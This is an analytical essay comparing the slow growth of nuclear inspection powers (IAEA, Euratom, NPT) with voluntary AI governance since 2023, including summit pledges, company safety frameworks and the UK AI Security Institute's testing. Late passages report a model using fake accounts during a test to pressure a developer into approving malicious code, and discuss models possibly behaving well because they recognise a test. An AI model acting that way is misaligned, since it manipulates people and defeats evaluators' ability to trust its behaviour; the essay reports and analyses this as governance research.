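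The United States, Britain and Canada tried to control nuclear technology by buying up uranium. For several years their joint purchasing agency acquired almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Neither measure of governance speed would count this, because the three countries used purchase contracts and did not regulate anyone.

### The IAEA and its Statute

The next attempt began on 8 December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in a speech to the General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give it some of their weapons material for peaceful use, gradually shrinking the stocks available for bombs. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium 235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Fischer writes in a later article, *Looking back*, that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that by 1957 none was likely to be carried out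 soon.

A conference of 81 nations approved the IAEA's *Statute* in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute gave the Agency the right to apply safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material does not go to military use, in only three situations:

- A country had received material, equipment or other help from the Agency or through it.
- The parties to a nuclear deal between countries asked the Agency to check it.
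- A country asked the Agency to check some of its own nuclear activities.

When a country received help through an Agency project or asked for safeguards, Article XII of the IAEA Statute let the Agency examine the design of a reactor, require operating records and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that they needed. If the country broke its undertaking, the Agency's Board of Governors had to report this to all members and to the UN. The Board could also cut off assistance, call for the return of material and seek to suspend the country's membership rights. But a country that built a reactor from its own resources and didn't ask for help or safeguards did not have to admit inspectors.

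Many members of the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted it to remain without a working safeguards system. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the Agency should not set up a safeguards division for the present. The Board defeated the proposal by 17 votes to 6. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved special rules for a single Japanese research reactor because Canada was supplying the uranium and both countries wanted to get the safeguards system started.

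The IAEA issued general safeguards rules on 31 January 1961, in *The Agency's Safeguards*. They covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, in practice mostly research reactors. A companion document of June 1961 set out how inspectors should behave. The host government had to approve each inspector and could withdraw its approval at any time. Before a routine visit, the government received at least a week's notice, with the inspectors' names and time of arrival, and it could choose their route into the country. Fischer recalls that the idea of foreign officials inspecting their most advanced laboratories shocked many governments.

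The Agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at NORA, a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. According to the IAEA agreements with Norway, the country had proposed a joint research programme and leased enriched uranium for it. Because the inspection was part of a bargain Norway had sought, it tested the Agency's procedures but hardly tested its ability to inspect an unwilling government.

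### Euratom

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom by a treaty that took effect on 1 January 1958. The treaty made plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use the property of Euratom. Companies that lawfully held this material kept an unlimited right to use and consume it, so Euratom's ownership restricted companies much less than the US government's ownership of fissionable material under the 1946 Act.

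The inspection rules were stricter. They survive in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Anyone who runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics and keep records for Euratom's executive. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. Suppose that the manager of a fuel plant refuses to let them in:

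1. The executive asks the president of the Community's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days.
2. If waiting would be dangerous, the executive can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards.
3. The national government must then make sure that the inspectors get in.

A company that breaks the rules may receive a warning or lose financial and technical help. In more serious cases, it may have to work under outside administrators for up to four months or surrender its nuclear material. The penalties don't include fines, but a plant that lost its fuel could have to shut down.

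Euratom set up its corps of inspectors in May 1960, and by the end of that year they had visited every member state with nuclear installations. The table compares the three bodies at their founding.

| Power | UN Commission, 1946 | IAEA, 1957 | Euratom, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory information | None | Records and reports, in agreed projects | Records and plant details from every civil operator |
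| Compulsory access | None | In agreed projects | At all civil installations, by court order if necessary |
| Prior permission | None | Approval of plant designs and fuel reprocessing methods, in agreed projects | Approval of reprocessing methods |
| Power to stop or recall | None | Suspend help and recall supplies | Withdraw material or appoint administrators |
| Penalties | None | Loss of membership rights | Warning, loss of benefits and the measures above |
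| Who is covered | Nobody | States that ask for help or inspection | Civil operators in six states |

Euratom's powers do not cover the military sector. Its inspectors check that material goes to the use its owner declared, and the treaty exempts material being specially processed for defence or already in a military establishment. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, three months before Euratom had a corps of inspectors, and remained a member in good standing.

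Nobody has detected a major diversion of nuclear material from EURATOM's civil industry since 1958, which *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* attributes to the treaty's legal powers. Those powers may well have helped, but the members had other reasons not to divert material, including their alliances and their dependence on American fuel.

Euratom also weakened the IAEA. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with reactors and fuel under Euratom's own inspection. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested directly to Eisenhower, and the American governor on its Board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe. As a result, the IAEA could not inspect most of Western Europe until 1978. Fischer adds that the Soviet Union,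 which distrusted West Germany above all, then had no reason to help the IAEA develop its inspections. Euratom added one to the count of new institutions, but it took over inspection in countries that the IAEA had expected to cover.

### How the Agency gained powers

The IAEA became much stronger, and its history is the best support for the argument that a weak institution can be a useful first step. The Soviet Union began to support inspections in June 1963. The IAEA's Board extended the rules to reactors of every size in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968.

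Much of the pressure came from the United States, which decided that countries outside Euratom that bought American nuclear equipment or fuel would have to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Almost all of its partners objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and feared that the new ones might come from hostile countries. They gave way because they needed the fuel. By June 1964 the Agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

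The largest change came with the NPT, which took effect on 5 March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they had produced themselves. The Board approved a model agreement for these safeguards in 1971. Joining the treaty was still voluntary, but members without nuclear weapons could no longer choose which civil plants to open to inspection. The requirement did not apply to the three nuclear powers that had joined, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

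Even under the new agreements, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points" at locations the government had declared. For wider access they needed a special inspection, which required either the government's consent or a decision by the Board that the inspection was urgent and essential.

Röhrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, describes the Agency in its first decade as mainly a scientific and technical organisation, and dates its far-reaching inspection role from the NPT. She argues that it won acceptance partly because it both promoted and policed nuclear energy. The offer of reactors and training gave countries a reason to join, but some still resent the policing. In July 2026 Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna complained that safeguards took most of the Agency's regular budget.

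Barnett's expectation that early institutions would lead to binding rules fits this history fairly well. The IAEA's staff had written procedures and practised them for years before the NPT gave them a much larger job. But the UN Commission also started with wide support and no powers, and it never acquired any. The IAEA's new powers came from a supplier that could withhold fuel, a change in the Soviet position and a separate treaty. No one could have predicted these developments from an early founding date.

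### Refusal and deception

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. Agency inspectors checked the material Iraq declared, while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. They uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider rights. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had warned of roughly this danger in 1946, arguing that inspection would not be enough if governments kept control of their own plants.

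In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea openly refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Agency could report this to the Security Council, but it could not force North Korea to admit inspectors. Fischer judged in 1997 that the threat had been contained, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

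After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the country and found that it had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) uses the case to caution people who want to model an AI agency on the IAEA. The IAEA can investigate and report, but sanctions depend on the Security Council and on powerful governments, which may disagree or change their minds.

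Inspections were still useful in these cases. Measurements in North Korea exposed a false declaration, and a government's secret work is harder when it must be hidden from inspectors. Failures have also led to stronger powers. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the Agency at a distance when things went well and accepted a larger role for it after something had gone wrong. In 1997, after Iraq and North Korea, the Board approved a model protocol with wider access for inspectors, which each state may accept or decline. Powers that grow after failures are less reassuring to anyone who hopes institutions will be ready before harm occurs.

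### The length of the nuclear delay

The table gives the number of years from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to each founding and each first inspection. It shows a range where the source gives only a year or part of a year.

| Body or treaty | Founding or in-force date | Years after Hiroshima | First inspection | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | 24 January 1946 | 0.5 | Never | – |
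| IAEA | 29 July 1957 | 12.0 | 1962, in a project that Norway requested | 16.4 to 17.4 |
| Euratom | 1 January 1958 | 12.4 | Between May and December 1960 | 14.7 to 15.4 |
| NPT | 5 March 1970 | 24.6 | After the model agreement of March 1971 | More than 25.6 |

Counting new bodies puts the delay after Hiroshima at 171 days. The first international inspections that an operator could not lawfully refuse came about 15 years after the bombing, under Euratom. A worldwide system covering all of a member's civil nuclear material took over 25 years. At the national level, the American Act created inspection powers in just under one year.

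Judged by founding dates, nuclear governance arrived faster than AI governance. The first international nuclear body was founded half a year after Hiroshima, while the first AI institutes were announced about a year after ChatGPT. Only the NPT supports the claim that nuclear control took decades, and people who contrast those decades with the AI institutes are judging nuclear governance by its inspections and AI governance by its founding dates. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* describes a different delay. It makes a claim about results, drawing on the years after Hiroshima to argue that "peaceful stability" can take decades.

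A defender of the original comparison could reasonably distinguish the UN Commission, as merely a negotiating forum, from an AI safety institute, which employs people who test models. The IAEA would then be the first international nuclear body worth counting. But this distinction depends on technical ability, which neither measure includes, and it would also remove summits and declarations from the AI count.

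The starting point is also debatable. German chemists reported the splitting of the uranium atom in January 1939, and counting from then adds more than six and a half years to every figure. Counting from Eisenhower's speech instead gives only three years and eight months for the founding of the IAEA. The time between a body's founding and its first inspection is the same whichever starting point is used: two to three years for Euratom and four to five and a half for the IAEA.

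## Summit declarations and company pledges since 2023

A count of the nuclear bodies of 1946 to 1958 consists mostly of organisations that a statute, resolution or treaty created, whereas a count of AI governance since 2023 consists largely of promises. Governments have signed declarations at a series of summits, and companies have made public commitments that no law obliges them to keep. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and regards company commitments as the mechanism that actually operates on the most capable systems, although they have the weakest design of the six.

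### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises:

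1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
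6. Publish reports on what new models can and cannot do.
7. Carry out research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The document contains no deadlines. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

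The 2023 White House agreement with AI companies names no penalty. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that it did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against firms that deceive the public, and it might treat a broken promise as deception. But Anderljung and Korinek (2024) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that such general powers were never meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

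Biden's officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would continue. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated they would, Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others replied in general terms.

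### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anderljung and Korinek report that 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to cooperate and meet again, but accepted no specific duties. Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

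South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. The next day, 27 countries and the EU issued a ministerial statement. They aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the following summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not sign the declaration or the ministerial statement.

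Sixteen organisations made separate promises at Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, by the next summit. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

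The companies at Seoul also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely repeats all eight White House promises. Nine of the first 16 signatories had already made those promises in Washington. The count of founded bodies includes both sets of pledges, although for these nine companies much of the second set restated the first.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China was among them. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. The statement contained none of the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped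 for at Seoul. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with another non-binding declaration, which both the United States and China signed.

| Document | Signatories | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight safety and transparency practices | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 governments | Cooperation on frontier risks | None |
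| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Shared risk thresholds | Paris summit |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | A published safety framework | Paris summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | Wider access to AI and its benefits | None |

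These documents give no official the right to inspect a model or punish a broken promise, so they add no binding authority. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, calls the summits "AI summit pageantry" and argues that symbolic declarations can hide the lack of enforceable rules. This criticism is fair as applied to the declarations, but it leaves out the summits' other results. At Seoul, for instance, governments received a draft of the first international scientific report on AI safety, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

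### How far companies kept the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76 per cent of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

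The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. The individual scores printed in the paper reproduce the first average but give 42.9 for the second, probably because Adobe's score is misprinted as 36.7 per cent. A score of 50 would fit the paper's other averages and give a September average of 44.6.

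Signing early probably does not explain the gap. Six of the first seven companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, less than the average September signatory. Some promises were also a poor fit for the later companies, because a firm that mainly builds products on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect.

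Scores varied widely between promises. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made them averaged 84 per cent. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

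A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well could score zero because it has good reasons to keep its methods secret. High scores are also hard to interpret. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had strong commercial reasons to advertise this anyway, so their reports are weak evidence that the pledge influenced them.

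### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of it. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a regularly updated comparison by an organisation that tests AI models. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. The others were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

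*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the content of the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. These are demanding standards for a young field, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so companies often lacked commitments that another company had made.

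Much of the weakness was in the wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when they discussed pausing development, and usually left the final decision to their executives. The Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company had crossed its thresholds, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

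Some companies later weakened their published commitments. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In its August version, the company said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind added a provision that let it justify releasing a model by comparing the extra risk with the risk from competitors' models. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of these changes. Anthropic did publish detailed reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This met the requirement for a public explanation, but the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control.

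The record remained mixed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing overall grades to the Chinese company DeepSeek and to two companies that had signed at Seoul, xAI and Mistral. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a short summary of the grades, the best of nine companies received a B− for its safety framework and two failed. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but an independent panel of experts assigned the grades.

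### High compliance with easy promises

Even perfect compliance would not prove that voluntary promises work. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but thought the conclusion did not follow, because states choose which treaties to sign.

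Downs and colleagues used school orchestras to illustrate the problem. A school board member finds that an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals makes no more mistakes than one that has kept them, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the first orchestra may have switched to easier music. Judging compliance with a treaty likewise requires knowing its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

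In one model, two countries each impose tariffs of 100 per cent and would both gain from lower ones. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. In this example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. When parties can gain by cheating, an agreement with little enforcement will therefore last only if it requires only small changes.

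Downs and colleagues acknowledge an exception in the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts without strong enforcement, although the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Their argument also applies little where nobody gains from cheating, as with an agreement to use the same technical standard.

Of the original 16 companies that pledged at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, ten (63 per cent) had done so by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so this part of the pledge required nothing new from them. Of the other 13 signatories, seven (54 per cent) published one. The signatories also set their own thresholds and could revise them later, which made the pledge easier to keep.

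The promise to hold back a model that a company could not make safe was the demanding part, because a competitor might release a similar one. Companies also kept the most discretion over this promise. The pattern fits Downs and colleagues' theory, although uncertainty about how to measure the risks could also explain some of the cautious wording.

The pledge may still have prompted some companies to write frameworks. Its deadline fell in February 2025, and more than half of the frameworks appeared that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the timing alone cannot separate the effect of the pledge from that of the European rules then in preparation.

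### From the Seoul text into law

The best argument for soft law is that it lets people find out what a sensible rule looks like before a legislature imposes one. In 2023 nobody had much experience of managing risks from frontier models. Companies could try different methods, and lawmakers could later adopt those that seemed to work. Wang and colleagues recognise this advantage and add that voluntary measures can align practice across countries with different legal systems. Anderljung and Korinek call self-regulation a useful first step but doubt that it would give enough protection as competition grew.

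The safety framework is an example of a voluntary practice that entered law. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. The Seoul signatories adopted the practice in May 2024. In July 2025 it became part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 then made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers.

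| | Seoul pledge, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Companies that sign the code | All large frontier developers |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Risk thresholds | The company sets them, with advice from governments and others | Measurable levels, including one the model has not reached | The company explains how it sets and assesses them |
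| Consequence of breach | None stated | The AI Act's duties still apply | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", so a safety method that one company introduces voluntarily could become an expectation for the others. California requires companies to comply with the frameworks they write themselves. This gives legal force to promises that previously had none, but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. If a framework says only that executives "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor will find it hard to show that the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

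The Seoul pledge may not have caused the laws, even though the texts are similar. EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on special rules for models with systemic risk in December 2023, five months before Seoul. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, already called for written safety protocols when its sponsor introduced it in February 2024. Both legislatures therefore had their own reasons to act, and the companies had developed the framework independently of the summit.

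The pledge's more likely contribution was to spread the practice. It won public support from companies in several other countries, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, for an idea that three leading American and British developers had already tried. By 2025 lawmakers had a dozen examples to study, and companies could no longer easily argue that writing such a document was impractical. That is a real achievement for a voluntary promise, but it depended on legislatures that were already willing to regulate. No such legislature backed the ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds, and the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies was also voluntary.

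## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government and studies their risks. Ministers founded it in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, without asking Parliament for a statute, so it scores zero on all six items of the checklist for binding authority. It is still unusually capable. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

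In 2023 the institute was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and from November the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but gained no new legal powers with the change. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, told the chair of a Commons committee in a letter that the word "security" better matched the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

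Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written answer to Parliament in April 2026 that the institute's role is to build an evidence base about AI risks to inform the government's decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put the institute's funding at £80 million a year and global AI spending at more than £2 trillion. The ratio of 1 to 25,000 exaggerates the mismatch, because the larger figure covers all AI spending, not only the development of frontier models. The institute also competes with private firms for staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting leading technical specialists despite paying less.

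### How the institute gets a model to test

Every early test begins with a company's offer, under the arrangement that four developers accepted at Bletchley. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer decides whether to offer a model, and when. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier parliamentary answer, states that the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.
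2. The developer also decides how much the testers can see. During 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the British institute and its American counterpart to test and strengthen the safeguards on their models. Developers gave the testers deep access to their systems for this work, according to Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.
3. The institute runs its tests. In one of them, a model tries to complete the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network.
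4. The institute tells the developer about any weaknesses and may publish its results. The developer chooses which weaknesses to repair.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model.

If a developer refuses at the first step, officials can usually still test the model after its release, but only with the access any customer has, and too late to find a flaw before the public has the model. If a developer disputes a finding at the fourth step, it can release the model anyway. The institute can then try to persuade the company or publish its own view, but it cannot order a delay.

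### Results without legal powers

By October 2025, less than two years after its founding, the institute had tested over 30 models. The IAEA took at least four years to carry out its first inspection, which also depended on the host's consent. But Narayan's figure combines tests before and after release, so it does not measure how often companies gave early access.

The clearest example of a useful result came in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of weaknesses in software the internet depends on. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the institute published a thorough test of the model's hacking abilities within six days. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack without human help. Two days later the government sent an open letter to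 British business leaders.

Officials with a legal right of access could hardly have acted much faster. But it was Anthropic's decision, not the test, that kept the model off the market. The company had already decided against a public release and was sharing the model with selected American companies so that they could fix their systems. The institute gave the British government its own evidence about the danger within days, so the government did not have to rely on the developer.

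In early September 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The following month, news emerged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts during one of the institute's tests to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested.

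Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge the institute "highly effective", citing dozens of vulnerabilities it found before models were released. This is good evidence of technical skill, but we can't tell from the number of flaws how serious they were or how many the companies fixed. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent testers use. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, so the institute has added more to the count of new institutions than its own single entry.

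### Refusals, a White House hold and a disputed finding

The institute's access to models was patchy from the start. In May 2024 a committee of MPs reported that it had been unable to obtain some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, urged the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Wired-Gov. This would have penalised developers through bad publicity, since British law provided no other penalty.

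Two years later the institute faced a different difficulty, because the American government began to control who could access American models. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports.

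In early September Anthropic declined to submit its next model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the decision caused fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

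Critics drew opposite lessons from the refusal. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that a less censorious country might get software earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* includes both views, but also mentions that OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before and that Anthropic had provided Mythos Preview in April. One refusal might therefore not be a policy, and the next launch would be a better guide to whether it is.

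On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also describes the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that for Anthropic this was the second refusal in a month. Narayan lobbied for a change, and the institute regained access after 17 days. The minister was "very confident" that British testers would see the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country reliant on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

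The September hold is worse for the voluntary system than the refusal over Mythos 5.1. A company that declines to share a model may change its mind if the testers win its trust, but good relations with the testers could not prevent a request from the companies' own government.

The test of Mythos 5 also left the institute and Anthropic disagreeing about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could have come from better training, or the newer models could have realised that someone was testing them. If training explains the result, the newer models are probably safer in ordinary use, but if they behaved well because they recognised a test, their behaviour is little evidence of how they will act elsewhere. If the law required prior permission, an official could withhold approval until the company had settled the question. Under the British arrangement, the company can sell the model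 while the disagreement remains unresolved.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest official examination of the institute came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of eleven Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had waited almost two months for an answer to its request to see the institute, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October 2026, after representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (witness list in Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

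The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but notes that it "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee identified ten gaps, which the table lists beside the closest items on the checklist for binding authority.

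| | What the committee found missing or inadequate | Closest item on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk | None |
| II | Statutory powers to obtain access to models | Compulsory access |
| III | Independent verification of companies' safety claims | Compulsory access |
| IV | Controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of models | Who is covered |
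| V | Evidence of safety before release | Prior permission |
| VI | Mandatory reporting of incidents | Compulsory information |
| VII | Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Power to stop or recall |
| VIII | Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Prior permission |
| IX | Liability and redress | Penalties |
| X | Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The match is approximate. A duty to produce safety evidence amounts to prior permission only if an official can reject the evidence. Liability usually means paying the victims of harm, whereas the checklist covers punishment for a breach of duty.

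The second and seventh gaps affect the institute most directly. Without powers over access, officials may not learn that a model is dangerous, and even if they do, they may be unable to act without a power to halt deployment. Filling only one of these gaps would leave a serious weakness, because a right to stop a model is of little use to officials who have not examined it.

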